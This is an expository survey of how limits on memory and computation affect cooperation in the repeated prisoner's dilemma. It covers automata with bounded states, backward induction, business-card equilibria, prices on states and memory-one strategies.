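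In the prisoner's dilemma, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, so it is not a game of common interest. The theorem therefore does not explain the result of the 1978 model, in which players recalled only the other's last action. Aumann, Kurz and Cave repeatedly removed strategies that never did better than some alternative and sometimes did worse. Of the eight strategies, only tit for tat remained. Aumann and Sorin call this a purely computational finding with no clear theoretical explanation. Even in common-interest games, their theorem does not cover players who randomise. In a game that gives each player 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise, such players can be in equilibrium at almost any average payoff between 0 and 1.

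### Best responses with equal recall

Zhu and Lin (2025) show in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* that a player gains nothing by remembering more than the last n rounds if the other players' strategies are known and depend only on those rounds. Those rounds contain everything that affects how the others will act next, so older events cannot improve the player's predictions. Some best response therefore also uses only the last n rounds, and it need not randomise. If the other players have different recall lengths, the player needs only the longest of those lengths.

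An equilibrium among players with short recall therefore remains an equilibrium if the players' recall gets longer, because nobody can use the extra memory to find a better reply. Longer recall can also add equilibria in an endless game. Zhu and Lin also prove that for every finite n, including zero, there is a Nash equilibrium in which all players use strategies with recall n, though they may have to randomise. This adds little for the prisoner's dilemma, where always defecting is an equilibrium at any recall length. It matters more in games like matching pennies, which have no equilibrium without randomising, and in the larger class that Zhu and Lin study, where the players' actions can change the game they face next.

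Their result on best responses assumes that any randomising happens afresh in each round. If the other player instead randomly picks one of several strategies at the start and keeps to it, the early rounds contain clues about which one. A player who forgets those clues may do worse, so the best response can require a longer memory than any of the possible strategies uses. Zhu and Lin show that finding this best response is also computationally hard.

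## Cooperation when players cannot count to the last round

In an endless game, a patient player can always lose future cooperation by defecting. In a game with a known last round, that risk disappears in the last round, and the standard backward induction argument implies that cooperation never starts. This argument depends on players being able to count the rounds. If they can't, or if they need their memory for something else, cooperation can be an equilibrium again.

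### Backward induction

Suppose Ann and Bob both know that they will play exactly L rounds, and each wants the highest possible total payoff. The argument has four steps:

1. In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.
2. Nothing comes after round L, so both players defect in it, no matter what happened earlier.
3. Both can foresee this. Nothing they do in round L − 1 will change round L, so they defect in round L − 1 as well.
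4. The same reasoning applies to round L − 2, and so on back to the first round.

Both players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium, even if they can randomise. Suppose an equilibrium had some cooperation, and let t be the last round in which either player might cooperate. That player could follow the same strategy before round t and defect from then on. This gains at least a point in round t if they would otherwise have cooperated. The player loses nothing in later rounds, because they would have earned 1 per round anyway and defecting never earns less than that.

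This proof assumes that the player can carry out the improved strategy, a premise the four steps leave out. When t is the last round, the strategy is to play as before until round L and then defect, so the player must know when round L arrives. A limit on the number of states in a player's automaton can make this impossible. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the induction then fails because it assumes intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out.

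In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman keeps the other premises. Players still maximise their payoffs, have complete information about the game and know how long it lasts, but they must choose an automaton of limited size to play it for them.

### A hundred rounds with 99 states

Suppose L = 100 and the opponent uses grim trigger. A player who first defects in round d earns 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round d, and at most 1 in each later round. The total is at most 102 + 2d.

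| First defection | Highest total | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 97 | 296 | 97 |
| Round 98 | 298 | 98 |
| Round 99 | 300 | 99 |
| Round 100 | 302 | 100 |
| Never | 300 | 1 |

A player can beat the 300 points from cooperating throughout only by defecting for the first time in round 100, which takes an automaton with 100 states. Suppose an automaton with fewer states could first defect in round 100. It would have to be in the same state in two different rounds, say 40 and 60. The other player cooperates throughout, so the automaton gets the same input after both rounds and must behave the same way. If it defects in round 100, 40 rounds after round 60, it must also defect in round 80, 40 rounds after round 40. Any other repeated state would also bring the first defection forward, so all 100 states must be different. A hundred states are enough because the first 99 can cooperate in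 turn and the last can defect.

If neither player can use more than 99 states, two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium. The best available deviation is to defect in round 99, which yields 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, no more than cooperating throughout. Grim trigger takes two states, so this equilibrium exists for any limit from 2 to 99. The upper bound depends on the payoffs. If the temptation were 6 instead of 5, defecting in round 99 would yield 301, and the highest limit would be 98.

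The University of Illinois course slides *Rationality and Complexity* make the same claim for tit for tat, that it is an equilibrium strategy whenever the limit on states is at least two and below the number of rounds. This is true with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which Yue and Mengrui use in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, another set of slides on the same research, but it is false with 5, 3, 1 and 0. A 50-state automaton that cooperates 49 times, defects once and then starts again earns 301 points against tit for tat, because it defects in the last round and loses only one point through its earlier defection. At these payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if the limit is 49 states or fewer.

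The grim-trigger result also assumes that automata cannot change state at random. Suppose a player takes the 99-state automaton that first defects in round 99 and adds a coin flip in its first state to decide each time whether to stay there for another round. The automaton then first defects in round 99 with probability 1/2, in round 100 with probability 1/4, and never with probability 1/4. Against grim trigger, this earns 300.5 on average, slightly more than cooperating in every round.

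Cooperation can survive when only one player is unable to count to the last round. Suppose Ann has no limit and Bob has at most 97 states. Ann plays grim trigger but defects in round 100 whatever happens, and Bob plays ordinary grim trigger. Ann gets 302, the most anyone can get against Bob's strategy, and Bob gets 297. Bob would earn more by first defecting in round 99, for 300, or in round 98, for 298, but the latest he can do so is round 97, for 296. Backward induction requires both players to keep moving their first defection earlier in turn, and it stops here because Bob cannot gain by doing so.

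### Players with more states than rounds

Neyman's 1985 theorem also covers automata that are easily large enough to count all L rounds. As Neyman restates it, for any positive whole number k and any sufficiently large L, if both automata have between L^(1/k) and L^k states, some equilibrium in which players randomise has payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 3 and a million rounds, the automata can have anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states. If a million rounds is enough for the theorem to apply, each player can average at least 2.67 per round.

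Simple grim triggers would not work here, because players with spare states would use them to count. The equilibrium therefore has to give them something else to remember. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, two computer scientists who extended Neyman's result in 1994, used what they called business cards. The University of Illinois slides outline the procedure:

1. Each player picks a random sequence of d moves, their card, and plays it in the first d rounds.
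2. The players spend another d rounds evening out any differences in score caused by the cards. Otherwise they would choose whichever card scored best, and the cards would not be random.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They show that they still remember both cards by playing a combination of the two, with one action wherever the cards match and the other wherever they differ. Then they return to step 3, and they repeat these two steps until the game ends.

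If either player departs from this, the other defects for the rest of the game.

During the cooperative stretch, every input is the same, so the only record of the other player's card is the automaton's current state. The automaton therefore needs a separate set of states for each card the other player might have chosen.

Here is a made-up example of how this prevents counting. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and each card has ten moves, which allows 1,024 cards. After the first 20 rounds, the players repeat a 50-round loop: 39 rounds of cooperation, one joint defection to mark the start of the test, and ten rounds in which they play the combined cards. That takes 50 states for each card, or 51,200 in all. Suppose this uses every state the limit allows.

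Ann has enough states to count to 1,000 many times over, but she needs them for the cards. To defect in the last round after seeing one particular card, her automaton must distinguish the last loop from the earlier ones, so it needs a separate state for each of the remaining 980 rounds instead of 50 for the loop. The extra 930 or so must come from the states set aside for about 19 other cards. If Bob has the card she prepared for, Ann gains 2 points. If he has one of the 19 she gave up, she fails the test and loses well over 1,000 points, because Bob defects from then on. Her average gain is about 0.002 points and her average loss is more than 18.

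With these numbers the players average about 2.8 per round, because the test includes some joint defections. In a long game, the cooperative stretches can be longer, which brings the average closer to 3.

### When the limit is too high to matter

Cards of d moves can distinguish 2ᵈ possibilities, so occupying all m states of an automaton takes about log₂ m moves. This is why such large automata can still cooperate. In a game of L = 10,000 rounds with a limit of L², or 100 million, states, about 27 moves are enough. But if the limit grows exponentially with L, the cards must take up a fixed share of the game, which reduces cooperation.

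Neyman's later work covers all two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough for one player's limit to be subexponential, meaning that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with L as the game gets longer. Both limits must also grow with L. The equilibrium payoffs then approach the whole range that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, in which Neyman published the general result, presents cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a special case. (Very unequal automata raise separate questions about who can punish whom.)

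Neyman also proves that for every game there is a constant c such that, if every player can have at least e^(cL) states, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as with no limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defection in every round. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) reports Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium if both players can have 2^(L−1) states.

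In a game of L rounds, an automaton can play any strategy if it has a separate state for each possible record of the other player's moves. There is one record before the first round, two before the second, and so on up to 2^(L−2) before the second-last round, for a total of 2^(L−1) − 1. In the last round the automaton can reuse any state that plays the right action, so it needs at most one more state. With 2^(L−1) states, players can use every strategy in the game, including all those that backward induction relies on. For 100 rounds, this is about 6 × 10²⁹ states.

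Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also give a limit on the number of states below which cooperation is possible. According to Halpern, if at least one player has fewer than 2^(cL) states in a game of L rounds, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), then sufficiently long games have an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε. For an average of 2.9, c is about 0.0076. The limit would then be more than 10²² states in a game of 10,000 rounds, but fewer than two in a game of 100 rounds, which is too few even for grim trigger. For short games, this theorem adds nothing to the simple argument about counting, and it leaves a wide gap between the sizes that allow cooperation and those that rule it out.

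### Programs and clocks

An automaton needs 100 states to count to 100, but a computer program needs only seven bits of working memory. In *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson (1986) replaced automata with Turing machines, which follow a finite list of instructions and can write on an unlimited tape. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* describes their finding that, in a game of fixed length, a Turing machine can easily compute a best response to any opposing Turing machine. Without a further limit, players could again defect in the last round. According to Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Megiddo and Wigderson showed that cooperation survives if the size of the machines is limited.

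Limiting a machine's instructions can sustain cooperation even if its tape is unlimited, because the machine still has to identify round L. There are only finitely many machines of a given size, and each first defects against a constant cooperator in at most one particular round. If the game is long enough, none of them first defects in round L, and two grim triggers are again in equilibrium. But the limit has to be much tighter than one on states, because a short program can specify the last round of a long game. A typical number near a million takes only about 20 bits to specify, and a round number like a million itself can take even fewer.

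In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein limit how fast players can compute. Their game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and a player who has not chosen an action by the next tick has to wait, which gives both players zero for that tick. Each comparison takes a whole tick. A grim trigger player needs one comparison per round, to check what the other player did. A player who also checks whether the last round has arrived needs a second comparison and misses a move. The other player treats the delay as a defection and stops cooperating. Two grim trigger players are therefore in equilibrium whenever mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff above zero.

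In this model, players who try to count reveal that they are doing so, so players don't have to fill up each other's memory. However, players are assumed to learn the game's length only when it starts. Mor and Rosenschein acknowledge that the limit on speed would have no effect if players could prepare a separate strategy in advance for every possible length.

### Can this explain cooperation between real players?

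Players can keep each other from counting by exchanging random codes, called business cards, through cooperation and defection. Mor and Rosenschein object that any noise would destroy equilibria that rely on exhausting a machine. With business cards, one mistaken move does end cooperation for good, but the same is true of Mor and Rosenschein's own equilibrium, which uses grim trigger. Yue and Mengrui call the result fragile for a different reason: a larger automaton could earn more.

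Players need the codes only when they have enough states to count to the last round. If neither can, ordinary grim trigger is enough. Cooperation is also possible when only one player is an automaton. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs an automaton with a perceptron, a simple kind of artificial neuron, and finds that they can cooperate in almost every round in equilibrium. The business cards are best seen as a proof that such equilibria exist rather than a description of how anyone plays.

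Another objection is that limited memory makes cooperation possible without making it likely. Always defecting takes only one state, so it remains an equilibrium however tight the memory limit. Simulations are mixed on which equilibrium players would reach. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* (1996), populations of automata that started out defecting often came to cooperate. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that cooperation in a game of fixed length could flourish for long periods but was eventually exploited and died out. He attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to restrictions on the strategy set, which left that game with many cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain if the available strategies don't include defecting at the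 end.

The most obvious objection is that people can count to 100, or write the round number down. Neyman replies that the limits can be far above the number of rounds. That works for very long games, but the theorems don't guarantee cooperation in a 100-round game between people who can count, like the one that Flood and Dresher ran in 1950. A rival theory handles such games more naturally. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that players who can count the rounds may still cooperate if they are unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. If Ann thinks Bob might always play tit for tat, for instance, she can do better by cooperating until near the end. Bob can then do better by acting like a tit-for-tat player even if he isn't one.

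Defenders of bounded memory can also reply that players who can count may not find it worth the effort. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that defecting in the last round against tit for tat gains only $2. If that gain is far enough in the future, it may be worth less than the cost of keeping track of the round number. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) uses the same idea to explain why two players might both choose tit for tat in a game of fixed length. Charging for memory seems more realistic than a strict limit of 99 states. But a charge for every state also gives a grim-trigger player a reason to drop the punishment state, which is never used while both players cooperate.

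## Why a price on memory weakens punishment

A cap on memory limits how many states a player can have, but states within the limit don't reduce the player's payoff. With a price, every state reduces the payoff, even one that is never used. In an infinitely repeated game, patient players can sustain cooperation with grim trigger under any cap of two or more states, but not under a price, however small.

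### How grim trigger unravels

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied the smallest possible price on memory. Each player chooses an automaton, preferring a higher average payoff per round and, when average payoffs are equal, fewer states. Economists call this preference lexicographic because a dictionary likewise compares words' second letters only when their first letters match. A player with this preference would add a thousand states to gain a thousandth of a point per round, but would drop any state that gained nothing. Rubinstein interprets the model as one in which players pay a tiny fee per round for each state, however often they use it. The fee is for running a strategy, not for working out which strategy is best.

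Suppose Ann and Bob both use grim trigger. Ann can delete her unused punishment state, which leaves her with always cooperate. Bob sees no difference, so she still earns 3 per round, with one state instead of two. But Bob can then earn 5 per round by always defecting, which also takes only one state. Once Bob defects, Ann does best by defecting too. Tit for tat fails in the same way, because two tit-for-tat players never use the state in which they defect.

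In Rubinstein's model, a threat can last only if the states needed to carry it out are also used in normal play. He compares this to social institutions and human abilities, which often decay when people do not use them regularly.

### Showing the punishment first

Players can give the punishment states a use by punishing each other at the start, before anyone has done anything wrong. Muhammad and Joseph study automata that defect for N rounds and then cooperate. This is the automaton for N = 2:

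| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | D | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 1 |

Two players who use this automaton defect twice and then cooperate forever. If either defects later, the other's automaton returns to state 1 for two more rounds of punishment. Players with two rounds of recall can use the same rule. The only difference here is that they begin as if someone had just defected. Each player's long-run average payoff is 3, because the first two rounds do not affect it. With discounting, the opening defections lower each player's payoff, to 2.62 at δ = 0.9.

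Neither player can now delete a state without losing payoff. Ann has to defect in the first two rounds and cooperate in the third. She sees Bob defect in both of the first two rounds, so with only one defecting state, she would either leave it after the first round or never leave it. If she cooperates too early, Bob's automaton goes back to its first state, which is why Muhammad and Joseph call it a password machine. With only one state in total, she could either always cooperate and earn 0, because Bob would never reach state 3, or always defect and earn 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, for an average of 2.33.

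The right length for the opening depends on the payoffs. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, uses a two-state version, win-stay lose-shift with one opening defection, and calls the states Showoff and Cooperative. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects against it averages 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. (Rubinstein gives this average as 1, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.) With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round of punishment is not enough, because always defecting earns as much as cooperating and uses one state fewer.

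Even with a long enough opening, the punishment states are no longer needed once the players begin to cooperate. From then on, Ann could switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates and get the same payoff. Rubinstein's main solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, excludes pairs of automata that allow such a switch. It requires that, at every round of actual play, neither player can switch to an automaton that gives a higher average payoff from then on, or the same average payoff with fewer states. Unlike subgame-perfect equilibrium, it does not cover histories that never occur.

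No semi-perfect equilibrium ends in lasting mutual cooperation. Once both players cooperate in every round, either can switch, without losing payoff, to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, so both automata must already have just one state. But two such automata are not in equilibrium, because each player would do better to defect.

How much punishment weakens depends on whether players can change automata during the game. Rubinstein (1998), in *Complexity Considerations*, treats the choice of automaton as a single decision that players cannot revise once play begins. If they could freely pick a new automaton every round, they would need only one state at a time, because the rule for picking automata would hold their memory instead. Semi-perfect equilibrium is a compromise that requires that players not want to change automata later, even though the game does not let them.

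### Taking turns

Players who take turns exploiting each other can be in semi-perfect equilibrium. Each uses an automaton with two states, which Rubinstein calls Give and Take. A player in Give cooperates and then moves to Take, whatever the other player did. A player in Take defects, and moves to Give only if the other player cooperated. If Ann starts in Give and Bob starts in Take, they alternate between CD and DC, and each averages 2.5.

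If Bob stops giving, Ann stays in Take and defects until he gives again, which leaves him with 1 per round. She needs Take for her own turns anyway, so the threat requires no extra memory.

Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection does not offer the same protection. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat the cycle CC, DD, with two states each. In her defecting state, Ann expects Bob to defect too, so his defection does not stop her from returning to cooperation. Bob can therefore defect in every round and average at least 3, instead of the 2 he gets from the cycle. In Take, by contrast, Ann waits for Bob to cooperate, and she can wait for ever. Rubinstein proves that semi-perfect equilibrium allows only the payoffs from constant mutual defection and those from mixtures of CD and DC that give both players more than their punishment levels.

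### The shape of every equilibrium

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop the requirement that players still want to keep their automata later on. They study Nash equilibria in which players who dislike complexity choose their automata once. Their main results do not depend on exactly how players trade payoffs against states. In any equilibrium of a game with discounting:

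1. Each automaton uses all of its states, since a player would delete any that it did not use.
2. Both automata have the same number of states.
3. The players' actions match one to one. If Ann takes the same action in two different rounds, Bob also takes the same action in both.
4. The players' states match one to one. Each automaton passes once through its opening states and then repeats a cycle, using each state of the cycle once per repetition.

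The second result holds because a player can best respond to an automaton by tracking only which state it is in. If Ann's automaton has three states and Bob's has five, Bob can therefore get his highest possible payoff against her with only three.

The third result is the most restrictive. Suppose that after some opening rounds, Ann and Bob repeat the cycle CC, CC, CD, DC. Ann cooperates three times and then defects, so she might use three cooperating states to count the rounds. But Bob defects in the third round. Ann can use one state instead, in which she cooperates until Bob defects, and then take her own turn to defect. She saves two states, and the play is exactly the same. *Complexity Considerations* compares this to two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can stop counting and simply follow the first. (With long-run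 averages, there may also be a phase between the opening and the cycle in which the actions do not match.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cycle can therefore contain CC and DD, or CD and DC, but never outcomes from both pairs. On a graph with Ann's payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other, the equilibrium payoffs form a cross. One line runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the other from (1, 4) to (4, 1). Without a price on states, the folk theorem allows payoffs throughout the area around these lines.

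Patient players can no longer keep many agreements that they could otherwise keep. For example, they cannot agree to cooperate for three rounds and let Ann exploit Bob in the fourth, because this combines CC with DC. For the same reason, players with limited recall cannot use rounds of CC and DD to signal the start of a long alternation.

Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a striking discontinuity because even the smallest dislike of extra states is enough to cause it. But with lexicographic preferences and long-run average payoffs, equilibria still exist along the whole line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

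### How high the price can go

Under lexicographic preferences, players never give up payoff to save a state. Muhammad and Joseph instead subtract a price λ per state from each player's long-run average payoff, so an automaton with three states and an average payoff of 3 is worth 3 − 3λ. In this model, every equilibrium at a positive price is also an equilibrium under lexicographic preferences, because a player can always get the highest possible payoff with no more states than the opponent has. Raising the price can therefore remove equilibria but never add any.

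An automaton that defects N times and then cooperates has N + 1 states, so against a copy of itself it is worth R − λ(N + 1). A player who always defects against it gets P for N rounds and then T once, and pays for one state. Two of these automata are in equilibrium as long as always defecting is no better, which means that

λ ≤ [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are as follows.

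| Opening defections (N) | States | Average payoff of always defect | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

A longer opening makes defection less attractive but requires more states. Openings of two or three defections support cooperation at the highest price, exactly 1/3 per state. At that price, a player with N = 2 pays 1 point for three states and keeps 2 of the 3 points.

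Muhammad and Joseph also prove that no other pair of automata can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher price. If the players end up cooperating forever, the structural results imply that each automaton ends in a single cooperating state and uses all its other states in the opening. A player who always defects can then get an automaton with n states to cooperate at least once every n rounds, for an average payoff of at least 1 + 4/n. Comparing this with 3 − λn gives the same limits as in the table.

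Players can sustain taking turns up to a price of λ = 1 per state. Each earns 2.5 − 2λ, and always defecting is better only when λ is above 1.5. But a player can also save a state by always cooperating. The other player then exploits them every second round, so they earn 3 and 0 alternately, which averages 1.5 − λ after subtracting the price of one state. This is better than taking turns when λ is above 1, because the price of a second state then exceeds what a player gains by taking their own turn.

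With these payoffs, at prices from 1/3 to 1, players can take turns exploiting each other but cannot sustain mutual cooperation, which would pay them both more before costs. If the temptation payoff T is 3.5 instead of 5, the order reverses, and players can sustain mutual cooperation at prices up to 0.75 but turn-taking only up to 0.25.

The next table gives the highest prices at which different outcomes are possible with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

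| Outcome | What Muhammad and Joseph prove | Their conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs possible with free states | 0 | |
| Lasting mutual cooperation, Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | |
| Lasting mutual cooperation, semi-perfect equilibrium | Impossible at any positive price | |
| Anything except mutual defection, semi-perfect equilibrium | Between 1 and 1.5 | 1 |
| Anything except mutual defection, Nash equilibrium | Between 1 and 2 | 1 |

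The proof for the first row is a counting argument. At a price of 0.1, for example, no player would use more than 41 states. There are finitely many automata up to that size, so there are finitely many equilibrium payoffs, whereas free states allow infinitely many. This alone would not matter much, since a finite set of payoffs can come close to every point in an area. The requirement that actions match is more restrictive because it confines the payoffs to the cross.

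The upper bound of 2 in the last row follows from the players' combined payoff, which is at most 6 per round. Any equilibrium other than constant defection requires at least two states each, leaving at most 6 − 4λ between them. Each player can guarantee at least 1 − λ by always defecting, so λ cannot exceed 2. In semi-perfect equilibrium, the players can only take turns, which yields a combined 5 per round and lowers the bound to 1.5.

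Muhammad and Joseph support their conjectures with computer searches for five sets of payoffs. They checked every pair of automata with at most two states, and also searched among automata with up to three. The conjectures remain open in general, but a short calculation confirms both for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With three or more states each, the players' combined payoff would be at most 6 − 6λ, which is less than the 2 − 2λ from always defecting if λ is above 1. That leaves two states each, so the cycle lasts at most two rounds. Steady cooperation with two states fails at any positive price, because always defecting earns as much with one state. Alternating between CC and DD is worth 2 − 2λ to each player, less than the 1 − λ from always defecting. Taking turns also fails when λ is above 1, so only mutual defection remains.

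### Paying to watch the other player

In *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, Banks and Sundaram (1990) also penalize an automaton for responding to the other player. They count its transitions (the arrows from one state to the next in a diagram) as well as its states. A state needs only one arrow if the automaton goes to the same next state whatever the other player does. In the version given as an exercise in *Complexity Considerations*, players care first about payoff, then about the number of states, and last about the number of arrows.

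This is enough to break the agreement to take turns. Two arrows leave Take, one to Give if the other player cooperates and one back to Take if they defect. While both players keep to the agreement, they never use the second arrow. Ann can delete it and move to Give whatever Bob does. Her play does not change, but she no longer responds to Bob. He can then defect in every round and earn 5 and 1 in turn, for an average of 3 instead of 2.5. The automata that open with punishment fail in the same way, because they never use the arrows back to the start once both players behave.

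In equilibrium, each automaton has exactly as many arrows as states. Only one arrow leaves each state, so neither player reacts to the other, and neither has a reason to accept a lower payoff now for the sake of later rounds. The players' actions in every round must therefore be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. If players try to keep down only the number of states, they can still use punishments that also serve another purpose, but if they try to keep down the number of arrows as well, no punishment is left.

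The effect also depends on what players can observe. In a game from *Complexity Considerations*, Ann can opt out, which gives her 2 and Bob 0, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives her 3 and him 1, or take, which gives her 1 and him 3. Patient players with lexicographic preferences can sustain trust and sharing if Ann learns in every round what Bob had planned to do, even when she opted out, but not if she learns his choice only when she trusts him. In that case, if Ann trusted Bob only in rounds when he shared, she would never see his plan to take, so he could drop it and use a single state that always shares. Ann's best response would be a single state that always trusts him, and Bob would then do better to take. The only equilibrium is for Ann to opt out every time.

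### Randomised automata and small talk

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, recover a folk theorem by changing two assumptions of Rubinstein and Abreu. They give each state a positive price, which they then let approach zero, and they allow players to choose their automata at random at the start. Equilibrium payoffs can then come as close as desired to any feasible payoffs, including those away from the cross, that give both players more than their punishment levels. These levels are defined for punishers who do not randomise.

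The players first punish each other, as in the earlier equilibria, so that the punishment states have a use. Then they play a long fixed sequence of actions, which Hernández and Solan call babbling. Finally, they repeat the cycle that gives them the payoffs they want, reusing some of the babbling states. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, an earlier version of the work, Hernández and Solan (2010) compare these three phases to two strangers who meet, exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business.

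The small talk hides which states a player will use again. Some of these states must accept two actions from the other player, one from the small talk and one from the cycle. If Ann knew which of Bob's states these were, she could choose whichever action suited her better and avoid punishment. She could find out with a large enough automaton, and under lexicographic preferences she would use one for any gain. When states have a price, the gain is too small to justify the extra states. As the price falls, the automata can get larger, but their total cost still tends to zero.

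Adding a price on memory or letting players randomise has less effect than doing both. If players cannot randomise, a small enough price leaves Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Letting players randomise without a price adds some equilibria, but Hernández and Solan do not know the full set. Their theorem also does not establish how high the price can be before cooperation breaks down, and the limits of 1/3 and 1 apply only to players who don't randomise.

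Hernández and Solan report an objection by Rubinstein and Abreu that randomising is itself complicated, so players who want to keep things simple would avoid it. Hernández and Solan reply that a firm that trains salespeople or buyers may be able to do complicated planning even if its employees must follow simple routines. It is also possible that nobody randomises. A salesperson who meets buyers from many firms does not know how each was trained, which has the same effect as facing a player who chose an automaton at random.

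### Players who foresee the consequences

In Rubinstein's argument, a player deletes a punishment state without considering how the other player will respond. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, assumes that players do consider this. In what Chen calls a lean equilibrium, neither player can raise their payoff by changing strategy, and neither can simplify their strategy without giving someone a reason to deviate. Two grim-trigger players are in lean equilibrium in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The only one-state strategy that does as well against grim trigger is always cooperate, and a player who switched to it would give the other a reason to defect.

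Every equilibrium under lexicographic preferences is also a lean equilibrium, so Chen's definition keeps all of those equilibria and may add others. Whether players would really show the restraint it describes depends on whether the other player would notice the change. If Ann deletes a state she has never used, Bob sees the same cooperation and has no particular reason to test her, so she keeps her payoff and uses less memory. Keeping the state makes sense if Bob can inspect her strategy or occasionally defects to test her.

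### Is the number of states a real cost?

Rubinstein calls counting states a very naive measure of complexity and admits to doubts about some details of the model. His argument depends most on the assumption that unused states count as much as used ones. That seems reasonable for a firm, which has to train employees before it knows which situations will arise, but less reasonable for a person who decides what to do about a betrayal only after it happens.

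In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2019) have players choose Turing machines instead of automata, and a player's payoff can fall with the time the machine takes or the memory it uses. If only time lowers payoffs, players have no reason to delete the instructions for punishment, because instructions that never run take no time. But checking every round whether the other player has defected does take time. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate could save that time by no longer checking, and the threat of punishment would disappear for much the same reason as in Banks and Sundaram's model.

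Chen also considers measures that leave out threat states, which an automaton never leaves and which hold the other player's payoff to the punishment level. Defecting forever is a very simple instruction, so it arguably shouldn't count. By this measure, grim trigger and always cooperate each have one state. Deleting the punishment does not reduce the number of states counted, so two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium even under lexicographic preferences.

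Charging for bits of working memory instead of states would not save grim trigger, because its two states take one bit to tell apart, while always cooperate needs none. But it would lower the charge for long openings, because doubling the number of states adds only one bit. Cooperation could then survive at prices that would rule it out under a constant charge per state. The limits of 1/3 and 1 therefore depend on charging per state, as well as on the payoffs. The cost of storing several strategies would also depend on how memory is charged for, since automata that share states may take less memory together than apart.

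The weakening of punishment also depends on the assumption that automata are finite. *Complexity Considerations* cites a 1990 result by Alejandro Neme and Luis Quintas for players who dislike extra states but may have infinitely many of them. When payoffs are long-run averages, any feasible payoffs at or above the punishment levels are possible again. Deleting one state from an infinite automaton still leaves infinitely many, so giving up a punishment does not lower a player's state count.

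The model also assumes that players can find the best balance between payoff and simplicity, which can be harder than finding the best strategy when states are free. *Complexity Considerations* accepts this and argues that in real life people commonly plan carefully around the limits of whoever will carry out the plan, often their own future selves. On this view, the price on memory reflects the difficulty of following a rule day after day, so someone can think hard about which habits to adopt and still want those habits to be simple.

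## Whether the player with more memory wins

In most of the results so far, both players have the same limit. If Ann can remember more than Bob, her advantage depends on how much she already knows about him. If she knows his strategy and it is fixed, the extra memory gains her nothing. If she first has to find out which of many strategies he is using, extra memory can help, but in a game of pure conflict she may need exponentially more than he has.

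### Replacing a long memory with a short one

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, consider an endless prisoner's dilemma without discounting. Suppose Bob uses a memory-one strategy, while Ann's choices can depend on everything that has happened. Press and Dyson prove that some memory-one strategy for Ann would give both players the same average payoffs. She can construct it from her own behaviour:

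1. Record a long stretch of play, and sort the rounds by the outcome of the round before: CC, CD, DC or DD.
2. In each of the four groups, work out how often Ann cooperates. These frequencies are the cooperation probabilities of the new strategy.
3. Within a group, Bob cooperates with the same probability whatever happened earlier. Ann's longer memory affects when she cooperates, but it cannot make her cooperation coincide with his more often than chance would.
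4. The new strategy therefore leads from each outcome to every other as often as the old one did. The four outcomes keep their long-run frequencies, and both players keep their average payoffs.

(If play could settle into more than one pattern, Ann also has to choose suitable opening moves.)

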